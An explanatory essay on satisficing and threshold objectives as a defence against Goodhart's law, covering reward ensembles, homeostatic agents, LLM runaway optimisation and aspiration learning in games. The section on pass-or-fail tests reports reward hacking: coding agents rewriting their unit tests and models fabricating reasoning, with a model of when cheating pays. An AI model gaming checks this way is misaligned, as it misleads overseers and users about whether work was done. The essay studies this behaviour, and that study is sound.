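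Suppose a model drafts three answers, with scores of 9, 7 and 5 for helpfulness and 2, 6 and 9 for harmlessness. With a harmlessness threshold of 5, the rule discards the first answer and returns the second. Adding the scores would select the third, and using helpfulness alone would select the first. A developer can change the threshold immediately for a different user or task, whereas constrained training would need another training run.

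Best-of-n selection limits unusual behaviour because it draws a fixed number of answers. A rule that selects by thresholds keeps the same limit, whatever the thresholds are, as long as it also draws a fixed number of answers rather than drawing until one passes, which removes the fixed limit.

The main reward is still a proxy, so its flaws matter when it is maximised. It therefore makes sense to maximise the reward that stays reliable longest and put thresholds on those that become unreliable early. If the main reward is the weakest proxy, thresholds on the others give little protection.

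### The cost of learning which options pass

An agent that doesn't know its options has to spend attempts finding out which of them pass. Reverdy and colleagues calculated how the number of these attempts grows when the agent chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options. They found that the number stays bounded if the agent has a threshold and also accepts some doubt about which options pass, but not if it has a threshold alone.

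An agent that requires certainty must keep testing options that look unsatisfactory, in case bad luck explains their results. Suppose rewards vary normally with a standard deviation of 5, and an unsatisfactory option averages 5 less than the worst satisfactory one. Over a long run of T choices, the agent must try the unsatisfactory option at least about 2 ln T times, which is roughly 14 times in 1,000 choices and 28 times in a million. As with a maximiser, this number grows slowly but without limit.

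An agent that accepts a chance δ of being wrong can stop testing after a finite time. The number of tests it needs grows roughly in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε², where ε is the gap between the options it must tell apart, and doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on choosing. Reducing the accepted chance of error from 10% to 1% doubles the number of tests, while halving the gap quadruples it. The agent therefore needs many tests when the threshold is close to the average of a common option, just as the trader had trouble telling 85% from 88%.

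These results rest on the assumption that the rewards measure what matters, so they support satisficing as a way to save effort but not as protection against a faulty proxy.

### Several judges with the same flaw

Because one reward model might be wrong, a developer can train several and accept an answer only if every model scores it above a threshold, which is the same as putting a threshold on the lowest score. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested groups of reward models, known as ensembles, in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. Using the lowest score reduced over-optimisation, as did other cautious rules. Later tests showed that ensembles do not eliminate it, because their members share some errors.

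The share of mistakes that the reward models have in common matters a great deal. Suppose each of five reward models wrongly approves 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all five approve a bad answer once in 100,000 cases. If half of each model's mistakes come from a common flaw, such as a preference for confident language, all five approve about one bad answer in 20. Adding a sixth model with the same flaw would barely help, and training would steer the language model towards the bad answers that all the reward models approve.

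Models trained on the same data are likely to share such flaws. Wang and colleagues note that when one language model supplies the feedback for another, the reward inherits the first model's blind spots. Several metrics protect better if they use different kinds of evidence, such as a human rating, a check of the sources and a test of whether a program runs.

### Why models exploit pass-or-fail tests

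A pass-or-fail test is a threshold. A program that passes all its unit tests, which are small automatic checks, earns one point however well it is written. If thresholds protect against Goodhart's law, training on such tests should be fairly safe.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that models often pass a check without doing the task as intended. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes models that guess an answer and invent the reasoning behind it, and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. A checker that tests only the final answer can't distinguish a sound proof from a fabricated one. The survey also cites evidence that shortcuts learned on one task can carry over to others and develop into deception.

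This happens because the threshold applies to each answer, while training maximises the share of answers that pass, just as the school wanted as many pupils as possible above the pass mark. If seven of eight answers pass, the one failure has an advantage of −2.65, so training still strongly discourages it. This pressure stops only when every answer in the group passes, and even with a pass rate of 95%, about a third of groups of eight contain a failure.

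How strongly this favours cheating depends on what the model can control. Suppose a coding model makes an honest attempt 99.9% of the time, and 70% of those attempts pass. The remaining 0.1% of the time, it rewrites the tests, and they always pass. Under the objective given earlier, the best policy multiplies the probability of each option by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

If the model could tell in advance which honest programs would pass, every passing answer would become more likely by the same factor, so cheating would still make up only 0.14% of passing answers, as it did before training. With a small β, the trained model would be almost exactly a satisficer that draws from the passing options in proportion to their original probabilities, and the limit on expected harm from quantilisers would apply to it.

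But a model usually can't determine this, so it can only adjust how often it tries each approach. An honest attempt earns 0.7 on average and cheating earns 1, so the odds of cheating rise by a factor of exp(0.3/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is about 20, and the model cheats 2% of the time. With β = 0.02, it is more than three million, and the model nearly always cheats.

Harder tests make cheating more attractive in both cases. If only one honest attempt in 10,000 passes, cheating makes up 91% of passing answers even for the model that can identify which programs will pass. When honest success is rare enough, a very demanding threshold selects mostly for cheating.

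The exploitation of tests is therefore evidence against setting a threshold for each answer and then maximising the pass rate. It isn't direct evidence against setting a threshold for the pass rate as well. Reverdy and colleagues define satisficing for varying rewards using two thresholds, one for the reward and another for how often the agent must reach that level. The trader's 88% is a threshold of the second kind.

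A developer could cap a coding model's reward once it passes 70% of a set of problems. A model that reached 70% honestly would then earn the full reward and gain nothing by rewriting the tests. It might still cheat if it already did so, or if its honest attempts fell short of 70%. The developer would also have to accept a model that fails 30% of the problems, which is a serious drawback when the tests measure correctness well.

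## Whether agents keep several needs in balance over long runs

A coding model whose reward stops rising at a pass rate of 70% is neither rewarded nor penalised for going higher. A homeostatic objective is stricter because it sets a target level for some quantity and penalises any distance from it, above or below. Living bodies regulate hunger and temperature roughly like this, and some researchers think artificial agents should treat their goals the same way.

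### Too much as well as too little

A simple homeostatic penalty for a quantity x with a set point x* is (x − x*)². A one-sided threshold k penalises only a shortfall, and its penalty is max{k − x, 0}. If x* and k are both 100, a level of 90 has a homeostatic penalty of 100 and a threshold penalty of 10. A level of 110 has the same homeostatic penalty but no threshold penalty. A level of 10,000 also has no threshold penalty, but its homeostatic penalty is about 98 million.

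*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) uses this penalty for an artificial agent whose energy has a set point of zero. Energy falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 when the agent eats, so one meal offsets about 33 steps of energy loss. The run ends if energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. Starting from the set point, an agent would leave this range after 334 steps if it never ate, or after 11 if it ate at every step.

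An agent with several needs can add up the penalties, where each penalty is the squared distance of a need from its set point. If food is 10 units below its set point and water is 2 below, one more unit of food cuts the total by 19 and one more unit of water cuts it by 3, so the agent gains more by attending to the worse need. If the penalties were plain shortfalls, the two units would count equally. Extra food can't make up for missing water, because food above its set point adds a penalty of its own.

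Such an agent is still optimising, since it looks for the lowest penalty. It might use a lot of resources to bring a level within 0.01 of its set point when it was already within 0.1. A designer can prevent this by not penalising deviations within a band around the set point, which turns the objective into an aspiration set with upper and lower limits.

Like the upper limits on papers and teaching in the earlier example, set points discourage the agent from using slack on the measured features, but they don't direct it to anything unmeasured.

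Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that bounded goals lower the stakes of optimisation and so arguably reduce the effects of Goodhart's law. A thermostat shows how this could work. If its sensor reads two degrees too low, the thermostat heats the room two degrees too much and then stops.

### Food, drink and gold on a grid

An agent with several needs can't satisfy one and then stop. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes a world where different resources are found in different places and the agent's internal level of each one falls over time. If the agent stays where food is plentiful, its food level approaches the set point while its other levels fall.

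Pihlakas built small grid worlds to test whether agents keep several needs in balance. The agent moves around a five-by-five area and has to keep its food level, or both food and drink, within limits. Some versions add gold and silver, which it can collect without limit but should collect in balance. The score adds points for eating, drinking and collecting, and subtracts points for food or drink levels that are too low or too high.

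He tested three standard learning algorithms: DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and PPO and A2C, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In each of 100 trials, each algorithm trained for about a million steps, then did test runs of 400 steps on new maps. The language model GPT-4o mini had one practice run and one test run per task. For comparison, one agent moved at random and another followed hand-written rules. The table gives average scores, using the best of three network designs for each learning algorithm.

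| Task | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food within limits | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.3 | −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink within limits | −181.8 | −182.1 | −184.5 | −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Food, drink, gold and silver | −176.5 | −173.5 | −182.6 | −183.2 | −167.6 | 16.8 |

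DQN and GPT-4o mini did as well as the hand-written rules when more food was always better. Once food had an upper limit, they did no better, or barely better, than random movement. The hand-written rules show that the task was possible. Training and testing on the same map helped a little, but the best trained agent still scored −72.9 with one need to meet.

The worst scores may come from agents that ignored their needs rather than overate, though these totals can't settle which. Before rounding, GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two. Two versions of A2C got the same pair of scores on a fixed map. An agent that never ate or drank would produce this pattern. One that overate probably wouldn't, because its score would depend on how soon it found food, and it couldn't eat and drink constantly at the same time. Adding gold raised GPT-4o mini's score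 by 16.45, which is consistent with the model collecting gold and ignoring both needs.

Another task tested restraint by making food grow back more slowly when little was left and never once it was all gone. The random agent scored 9.0, while the best trained agent scored 4.7 and the hand-written rules 0.6. Pihlakas explains that the random agent took longer to find the food, which gave the food time to spread across the map. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent restrains itself deliberately.

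Averages can also hide rare failures. In experiments with DQN, Pihlakas saw cases where the agent did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. But the poor averages with bounded needs mainly show that these agents never learned the balance, rather than that they learned it and then lost it.

### Language models that start well

To study drift more directly, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map and gave language models only numbers. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ten times on each task, for 100 steps per run. After each step, the model saw the new levels and its reward, and its earlier answers stayed in view. There were four tasks:

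- harvest potatoes from a stock that regrows faster when more remain
- keep one level near its target despite random changes
- keep two independent levels near their targets
- divide up to ten units a step between two goals, each of which gives smaller rewards as its total grows.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both largely succeeded when they had one level to maintain. In the potato task, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much, though it didn't exhaust the stock. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum of 20 and then harvested too little. In one run it repeated harvests of two, three and four, although the stock returned to 20 even after a harvest of four. Taking four every time would have produced a third more food and kept the harvest constant.

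Both models did much worse on the tasks with two objectives. They often handled these tasks properly at first, then pushed one objective far beyond the other or beyond its target. These are four of the failed runs.

| Task | Model | Change in behaviour | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | GPT-4o mini | From step 31, usually took 5 more units of B than the time before | A 3 above target, B 10,978 above |
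| Two levels | GPT-4o mini | From step 42, kept taking B although it was above target | A 5 above target, B 227 above |
| Two goals | Claude 3.5 Haiku | From step 11, took only A | 1,076 of A, 154 of B |
| Two goals, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | From step 6, took only B | 125 of A, 1,105 of B |

In the first run, the model was still keeping A close to its target while B grew out of control, so it hadn't stopped regulating altogether. In another run, GPT-4o mini waited while an excess of B fell from 48 to 31. It then began taking five units at almost every step and finished 131 above the target.

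An explicit hint that balancing was beneficial considerably improved results on the two-goal task, but some runs still failed. Some failures were mild. In one run with the hint, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between equal shares and a six-to-four split, and ended with 659 of A and 571 of B.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that models usually don't recover after such a change. They prefer individual runs to averages because averaging can hide an imbalance. If one run ends with 1,076 of A and 154 of B, and another ends the other way round, the average is 615 of each. However, *BioBlue* gives no total scores or failure rates, only descriptions such as "frequently", so the published examples show that runaway behaviour happens but not how often.

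### What might cause the change

The context window was far from full, so running out of room for earlier messages can't explain the failures. The length of the run alone is also a poor explanation, since both models could regulate a single level for the same 100 steps. Both could also wait when that level was too high.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may imitate their own recent answers instead of following the original instructions. Some of the answers look like number sequences. GPT-4o mini took 15 units of B, then 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 325. In the two-goal run, it moved from an equal split to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, until it reached 0 and 10 and stayed there. Pihlakas and colleagues cite separate research that found language models similarly tend to repeat frequent actions. A later version of *BioBlue* favours this explanation in its abstract but leaves open why runaway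 behaviour appears only with several objectives.

A second possibility is that the models learned in training to assume that more is better, and return to this assumption when uncertain. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may have encouraged this. But consuming more B when it was already far above target lowered the reward, so a model maximising the stated reward would have stopped. This explanation therefore requires the models to have treated the quantity itself as the goal.

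Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that developers train models on a plain sum of several rewards, which can make it best to pursue one objective and ignore the rest. That can't fully explain the results of the task with two levels, because resources were unlimited and the levels were independent, so even an agent that added up the two rewards would have kept both levels near their targets. It can't fully explain the two-goal task either, because each reward had diminishing returns, so a plain sum would have favoured balance.

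Long repetition might instead shift the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it produces an answer. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this with boredom or fatigue in people, but they advise caution about the comparison and didn't measure activations. Pihlakas and colleagues point to Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, where models also began to fail and rarely recovered. Those failures had no clear link to when the models' context filled up. This makes it more plausible that the failure was a general problem in models of that period, but either imitation or a change in activations could explain it.

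The experiments can't separate these explanations because they never varied the likely causes independently. The tasks don't require a message history, so one test would be to show the model only its current levels. If the failures disappeared, imitation or drift would become more likely than a fixed tendency to maximise. Researchers could then replace the model's history with balanced choices written by someone else, or remove the rewards and the instruction to optimise them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list the effect of removing rewards as an open question.

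Nobody appears to have published a replication on models released in 2026. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced them. The abstract of the later version names no models. *BioBlue* is therefore a reason to test current systems on long tasks with several objectives, but weak evidence about how often they would fail.

### Diminishing returns and competing goals

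An online discussion of satisficing includes an argument that a maximiser could also balance its needs, without thresholds or set points, if its goals compete for resources and each goal has diminishing returns. Soft maximin, the concave scoring rule tested in the worlds with doors and bottles, relies on a similar idea.

Suppose a department has ten hours to divide between papers and teaching, and each hour is worth 3 if spent on papers and 2 if spent on teaching. A maximiser spends all ten on papers, so competition for limited time alone doesn't produce balance. Diminishing returns alone don't stop a maximiser either, because an agent with only one goal can always gain a little more by continuing.

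Now let x hours on papers be worth 3√x and y hours on teaching be worth 2√y. The best division of ten hours is about 6.9 for papers and 3.1 for teaching. If the department drifts to 9 and 1, a little more time on teaching is worth twice as much as the same time on papers, so a maximising department moves hours back to teaching. It keeps the two in balance, much as a satisficer would, without ever deciding that any level is good enough.

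The argument's proponent says it holds only under demanding conditions. Every part of the agent's utility function must have both properties, and there must be no hidden way to satisfy the competing goals together without compromise. People must also be able to live with the resulting balance. All this must remain true when the agent leaves its training environment or changes itself. Developers also need a reliable way to give an AI system these goals, which the proponent says they lack.

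An agent can avoid the compromise by finding more resources. With 20 hours instead of ten, the department would spend about 13.8 on papers and 6.2 on teaching, and both would benefit. Diminishing returns therefore limit how lopsided the agent's choices become, but not the total resources it seeks. A homeostatic agent that has reached its set points gains nothing from the extra ten hours.

Features the proxy omits are a more serious problem. In the example with a budget of 30, an agent that maximises √x + √y still reduces the unmeasured z to zero, because the proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies to any proxy that keeps rising with the features it includes. Papers and teaching would be balanced, but colleagues would have no time left to help one another.

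In *BioBlue*'s two-goal task, each goal had diminishing returns as its total grew, and the two goals competed for ten units a step. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept taking A in its failed run, even though another unit of B would have been worth about seven times as much as another unit of A by the end if each reward had been inversely proportional to that goal's total so far. The self-correction works for an agent that follows its rewards, but describing such rewards to a language model didn't reliably make it follow them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose using concave rewards during training instead, though they haven't tested whether that would prevent the failures.

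## Satisficing agents among other agents

A plan that was good enough for an agent last year may fail this year because another agent has changed its plan. Whether satisficing is stable therefore depends on how other agents respond to it. Economists and computer scientists have studied this mostly through aspiration learning, in which agents interact repeatedly and each one keeps its current action if its last payoff reached its threshold, and otherwise switches.

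### Two players with fixed thresholds

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Two departments might face this choice when deciding whether to lend each other equipment. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
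| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two maximisers that consider only the current round therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that both players are satisficers with a threshold of 2.

- If both cooperate, each gets 3 and carries on cooperating.
- If both defect, each gets 1 and switches, so both cooperate in the next round.
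- If only one defects, the cooperator gets 0 and switches to defecting, while the defector gets 5 and carries on. Both now defect, so both cooperate in the round after that.

From any starting point, the players settle into lasting cooperation within two rounds. They recover from an accidental defection in the same way. Other thresholds work less well.

| Threshold for both players | What happens | Long-run average for each |
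|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cooperation lasts if both start with it, otherwise both end up defecting | 3 or 1 |
| 2 | Both cooperate | 3 |
| 4 | Both alternate between cooperating and defecting | 2 |

The threshold has to be above 1, so that mutual defection isn't good enough, and no higher than 3, so that mutual cooperation is.

One demanding player can disrupt steady cooperation. If one player has a threshold of 2 and the other a threshold of 4, they repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate, then the demanding player defects alone, then both defect. The demanding player averages 3, the same as under steady cooperation, but the other player's average falls from 3 to 1.33.

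### Opponents that always defect

A satisficer with a threshold of 2 does badly against a constant defector. It gets 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects. Both payoffs are below its threshold, so it alternates between the two moves and averages 0.5. The defector alternately gets 5 and 1 and averages 3.

With these payoffs, the defector earns the same as it would have by cooperating. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 6 instead of 5, the defector would average 3.5 and have a reason to exploit the satisficer.

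Even with the original payoffs, satisficers with a fixed threshold can do worse than defectors in a population. Suppose a share s of players are satisficers, the rest always defect, and everyone plays a long game with a randomly chosen partner. A satisficer then averages 3s + 0.5(1 − s) and a defector averages 3s + (1 − s). The defector scores higher as long as there are any other defectors, so if players copy whoever does best, the satisficers gradually disappear.

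A satisficer that learned to defect against a defector would get 1 in that game instead of 0.5, and the defector would get 1 instead of 3. If satisficers made up a share s of the population, they would then average 3s + (1 − s) while defectors would average 1, so satisficers would be ahead whatever their share. But a satisficer with a threshold of 2 would never settle for 1, so the threshold has to be able to fall.

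### Thresholds that follow experience

In most work on aspiration learning, the threshold moves towards the payoffs the player receives. Suppose it moves a tenth of the way after every round, and two players start by cooperating with thresholds of 4. At first they alternate between cooperating and defecting, as they would with fixed thresholds, but by the ninth round their thresholds have fallen to 2.83. Mutual cooperation now meets those thresholds, so both players keep cooperating.

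The threshold has to move slowly. If it moves nine-tenths of the way each round and one player starts by defecting alone, the players take turns exploiting each other, because a player is content with 1 in the round after receiving 0 but not in the round after receiving 5. Each averages 1.75 per round for as long as the game continues.

In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) extended the model so that a dissatisfied player's chance of switching depends on how far the payoff fell short, and each threshold occasionally "trembles", or moves at random. According to Ray's summary of this work, both players eventually cooperate most of the time if thresholds move slowly enough and trembles are rare enough. The result also covers some coordination and common-interest games.

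Without the trembles, two players who both defect and have thresholds of 1 can get stuck, because neither has a reason to change. A small upward tremble makes one of them dissatisfied, and this player eventually tries cooperating. The other then receives 5, which raises that player's threshold too. When they return to mutual defection, both are dissatisfied and keep searching. A tremble can also interrupt cooperation, but both players' payoffs soon fall far below their thresholds of about 3, so they have strong reasons to switch again.

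Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters examined the prisoner's dilemma without random updates in 2001. *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) summarises both studies as showing that satisficing can lead to cooperation under a broad variety of conditions. But *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994), which required each player's threshold to match that player's long-run average payoff, found several possible long-run outcomes, generally including cooperation.

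Napel (2002) simulated a small bargaining game in which one player offers the other a share of some money. Satisficing led to efficient outcomes in the limit, but players who were slower to lower their thresholds tended to get more. Agents that compete for shares therefore have a reason to become more demanding, even if they all start with modest aims.

### More players and more choices

Stimpson and Goodrich extended the dilemma to many players. Each of N players has M units to divide between a selfish goal and a group goal. If player i gives uᵢ units to the group, the player's reward is

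(average contribution − k uᵢ) / (M(1 − k)),

where k lies between 1/N and 1 and measures the pull of the selfish goal. Everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything and 0 if nobody contributes. With two players, ten units each and k = 0.6, a player who contributes everything alone gets −0.25 and the other gets 1.25.

A dissatisfied player picks its next contribution at random. Stimpson and Goodrich ran 500 games for each setting, with thresholds that started above the reward for full cooperation. Pairs of satisficers usually reached or came close to full cooperation, even with many possible contributions. Q-learning players mostly ended up contributing nothing.

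The advantage shrank in larger groups. With ten players and a moderate number of choices, the satisficers' average reward approached 0.5, the average for contributing at random. Larger groups are less likely to all pick generous contributions at the same time, and thresholds fall while the players search.

Falling thresholds helped protect satisficers from exploitation. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that a satisficer among players who never contribute will probably learn to contribute nothing, provided its threshold starts at 0 or higher and falls slowly. With ten units to divide, their formula gives a probability of 60% or more if the threshold moves 1% of the way each round, and above 99.99% if it moves 0.1%. The slower setting takes about ten times as long.

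A cleverer opponent can still take advantage. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a method that they call pumping:

1. The opponent gives the satisficer low payoffs until its threshold falls and it settles on a safe action.
2. The opponent then lets it earn more than the safe action can guarantee, which raises its threshold.
3. The safe action stops being good enough, so the satisficer starts searching and the opponent can exploit it again.

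In one of their examples, the satisficer could have guaranteed a payoff of 2 per round but averaged less, though the loss was smaller when the threshold moved more slowly. In another game, an ordinary learning algorithm with no special knowledge of its opponent learned to exploit the satisficer when the threshold moved 1% of the way each round, but not when it moved 0.1%. Crandall and Goodrich report that a modified satisficer that learns its trembles from experience is provably safe from such losses, whatever its opponents do.

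A threshold that rises with success weakens the defence against Goodhart's law by adding selection pressure, but an agent with a fixed threshold can keep losing to a defector indefinitely. A possible compromise is to let the threshold fall after bad results but never rise above its original level. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with an initial threshold of 2 could then learn to defect against a defector, though it might also remain satisfied with a payoff of 1 after a cooperative partner arrived.

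### New partners each time

Cooperation between two satisficers depends on their meeting again, because a player who defects must soon face a partner who has become dissatisfied. If partners change every round, someone else faces that dissatisfied player instead.

Suppose that everyone in a large population has a threshold of 2 and that a share c cooperates this round. The next round's cooperators are those who cooperated and met a cooperator, and those who defected and met a defector. Their share is

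c² + (1 − c)².

If everyone cooperates, the share of cooperators stays at 100%. But if 1% defect, it falls to 98% in the next round, then to 96%, and eventually settles at 50%. The average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. With a threshold of 0.5, defectors never switch and cooperation dies out.

This helps explain why results about pairs don't carry over to every population. Lim and Wittek (2018) point out in *Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate* that cooperation remains rarer than defection in the usual evolutionary models of the prisoner's dilemma in which players update by aspiration. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) also gave players new partners each round, and a common threshold based on a statistic such as the population's average payoff. They found that part of the population kept cooperating in some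 settings.

### Satisficers that end up at the maximum

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' interests conflict, whereas in a coordination game they mostly want the same outcome but may fail to reach it. For example, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag and 3 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. When both are hunting hares, neither would switch to the stag alone, even though both would do better hunting it together.

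In *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011) proved that aspiration learners in a broad class of coordination games spend almost all their time at the outcomes that are best for everyone. The result assumes small, rare trembles and thresholds that move very slowly. The best outcomes must also be strictly better for every player than all the others, and must either give each player their highest possible payoff or treat the players fairly equally. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't qualify, because a player gets more by defecting alone than from mutual cooperation.

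They illustrated the idea by simulating six computers that had to form a network. Each computer gained 1 for every other computer it could receive information from and lost ⅛ for each link it set up. The best network was a ring in which each computer set up one link and so scored 5 − ⅛ = 4.875. The computers formed this ring nearly all the time. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata (2018)* reports that a related learning rule similarly converges to the best outcomes in coordination games.

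These results are good if the payoffs measure what people want, but worrying if the payoffs are proxies. The six computers' thresholds also converged to 4.875, the highest payoff available, so a group of satisficing agents had found the maximum. Thresholds that rise with success let agents reach the best choice without having to calculate it. If the payoff left out something that mattered, such as the security of the network, the theorem's guarantee would protect it no better than maximising would.

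### Firms that want average profits

Satisficing agents can cooperate at the expense of everyone else, as firms do in the economic model in *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000). The model has many separate markets, each with two firms. A firm keeps its strategy if its profit reaches a threshold and otherwise tries another. In the long run the threshold must be at least the average profit across the economy, because investors replace the managers of firms that earn less or take those firms over.

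Suppose the two firms in a market produce x and y at no cost and sell at a price of 1 − x − y. If each chooses the output that is best for itself given the other's, both produce ⅓. If they collude to maximise their joint profit, both produce ¼.

| | Price | Profit for each firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm maximises its own profit | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| The two firms collude | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

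The customers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay. Collusion adds 0.028 to the firms' combined profit and reduces the customers' gain by 0.097.

Dixon proved that the whole economy moves towards collusion:

1. Firms in a colluding market earn at least the average, so they are satisfied and stay as they are.
2. In any market where a firm earns less than its threshold, that firm experiments. Some of these markets happen to reach collusion and stay there.
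3. As more markets collude, average profit tends to rise, and outcomes that used to be good enough no longer are.

The process ends only when the firms in every market collude. No firm needs to communicate with its rival or even know that it has one. In Dixon's simulation, with 21 possible outputs for each firm, the competitive outcome was at first more common than collusion. Average profit then passed 0.111, competitive firms became dissatisfied, and collusion gradually took over. Profits sometimes dropped sharply along the way because many firms began experimenting at once.

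The proof requires that firms in some markets collude at some stage, that firms can earn equal profits while maximising their joint profit, and that a firm trying something new has some chance of picking any strategy. The threshold must also never exceed the profit from collusion. This condition can fail when one firm in each market is less efficient, because that firm earns less than the average even when all firms collude. It then keeps experimenting unless investors expect less of it. Dixon's model leaves out the cost differences and new competitors found in real industries.

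The outcome also depends on which firms a firm compares itself with. Dixon cites an earlier model in which firms copy the most successful firm in their own market. A firm that produces more than its rival also earns more, even as the price falls for both, so firms keep expanding until the market is fully competitive. Customers do well in this case, but badly when firms compare themselves with the rest of the economy.

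For the firms, this economy is stable among other agents. But profit is the only metric, and it leaves out customers' interests. Satisficing protects customers less than maximising would here, because two firms that each maximised their own profit would have charged less.

### When everyone can be satisfied

Researchers describe an outcome in which nobody wants to switch as a satisfaction equilibrium. In *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games (2023)*, each player i has a set fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) of satisfactory actions, which depends on what the other players do, written a₋ᵢ. A combination of actions is a satisfaction equilibrium if

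aᵢ is in fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every player i.

If each player has a threshold, fᵢ contains the actions whose payoffs reach player i's threshold. With thresholds of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only satisfaction equilibrium. With thresholds of 0.5, mutual defection is also one, and with thresholds of 4 there are none.

A Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept in game theory, is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium, because each player could get 5 by defecting. A Nash equilibrium may also leave everyone dissatisfied. Suppose two radio users can hear their messages only if both transmit quietly. If both transmit loudly, neither can fix the problem alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though both would be better off transmitting quietly. *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized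 Networks (2011)* uses this kind of mismatch between equilibrium and satisfaction to argue that researchers should model players with fixed requirements differently from players who maximise.

A satisfaction equilibrium exists only if the players can meet all their thresholds at the same time, just as one agent with several thresholds needs a state that meets them all. Even if an equilibrium exists, the players may not find it. Crandall and Goodrich give this example, with the row player's payoff first.

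| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3 | 3, 0.5 | 3, 0 |
| B | 0.5, 3 | 4, 4 | 1.5, 3 |
| C | 3, 1.5 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

If both players have thresholds of 2.5, only B with b satisfies both. Suppose they start at C and a. The row player is satisfied, but the column player searches until it finds c. The row player is then dissatisfied and searches until it finds A. The column player responds by moving to a, and the row player goes back to C, repeating the cycle. One player is always satisfied while the other searches, so they never try B and b together. If their thresholds fall as they search, they may settle for something worse.

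*Satisficing Equilibrium (2024)* defines "good enough" by rank instead of level. A player is k-satisficed if its action is among its k best responses to what the others are doing. All but a tiny fraction of games with many players have a stable outcome in which one player plays its second-best response and everyone else plays their best. But some two-player games with ten actions each have no stable outcome even if both players accept any of their top five responses. We can also infer little from rank about protection from a bad proxy, since a second-best action may score almost as high as the best.

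"Satisficing" has another meaning in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games (2021)*. A satisficing path is a sequence of steps in which any player who already has a best or near-best response keeps their strategy, while the others may change theirs. The paper uses this idea to develop a learning algorithm for games in which all players are in the same position, and proves when the algorithm converges.

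In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule has the opposite effect to a threshold of 2. Two cooperators may both move, because each could get more by defecting, while two defectors must both stay, because neither can gain by changing alone. Such a player is satisfied only with the highest payoff available at the time, so these results describe how maximisers reach equilibrium and are not evidence for good-enough goals.

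### Sharing a limited resource

Total demand matters more than any one agent's restraint in preventing overuse, although limits on what each agent wants seem well suited to the purpose. For example, a lake might hold up to 100 tonnes of fish. A stock of S tonnes grows by 0.4S(1 − S/100) tonnes a year, with a maximum of 10 tonnes when the lake is half full. Each boat wants 2 tonnes a year and stops fishing once it has caught them.

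Four boats take 8 tonnes a year, and the stock in a lake that starts full settles at about 72 tonnes. Six boats take 12 tonnes, which is more than the lake can ever replace in a year. The stock falls to 54 tonnes after ten years and 31 after twenty, and runs out in the 26th year. Until then, every boat meets its modest threshold of 2 tonnes a year. The decline doesn't show in the catch, and no boat's threshold mentions the stock.

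No boat has done anything that would have been harmful on its own, so the failure differs from adversarial forms of Goodhart's law such as pumping. Checking each boat's objective separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

A single maximiser can cause the same collapse. If four boats take only 2 tonnes each, they leave more fish for a fifth, and if it takes 4 tonnes, the total is again 12.

Agents sometimes have to take turns. Chasparis and colleagues studied games in which several users want a channel that only one can use at a time. Suppose the user who gets the channel receives 0.9 and the one who gives way receives 0.5. If both try to use it, both get −0.1, and if neither does, both get 0. A satisfaction equilibrium with thresholds of 0.5 could leave the same user giving way every time. Chasparis and colleagues found that when the users' positions are symmetric, aspiration learning with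 trembles gives them the channel equally often in the long run, so both would average 0.7.

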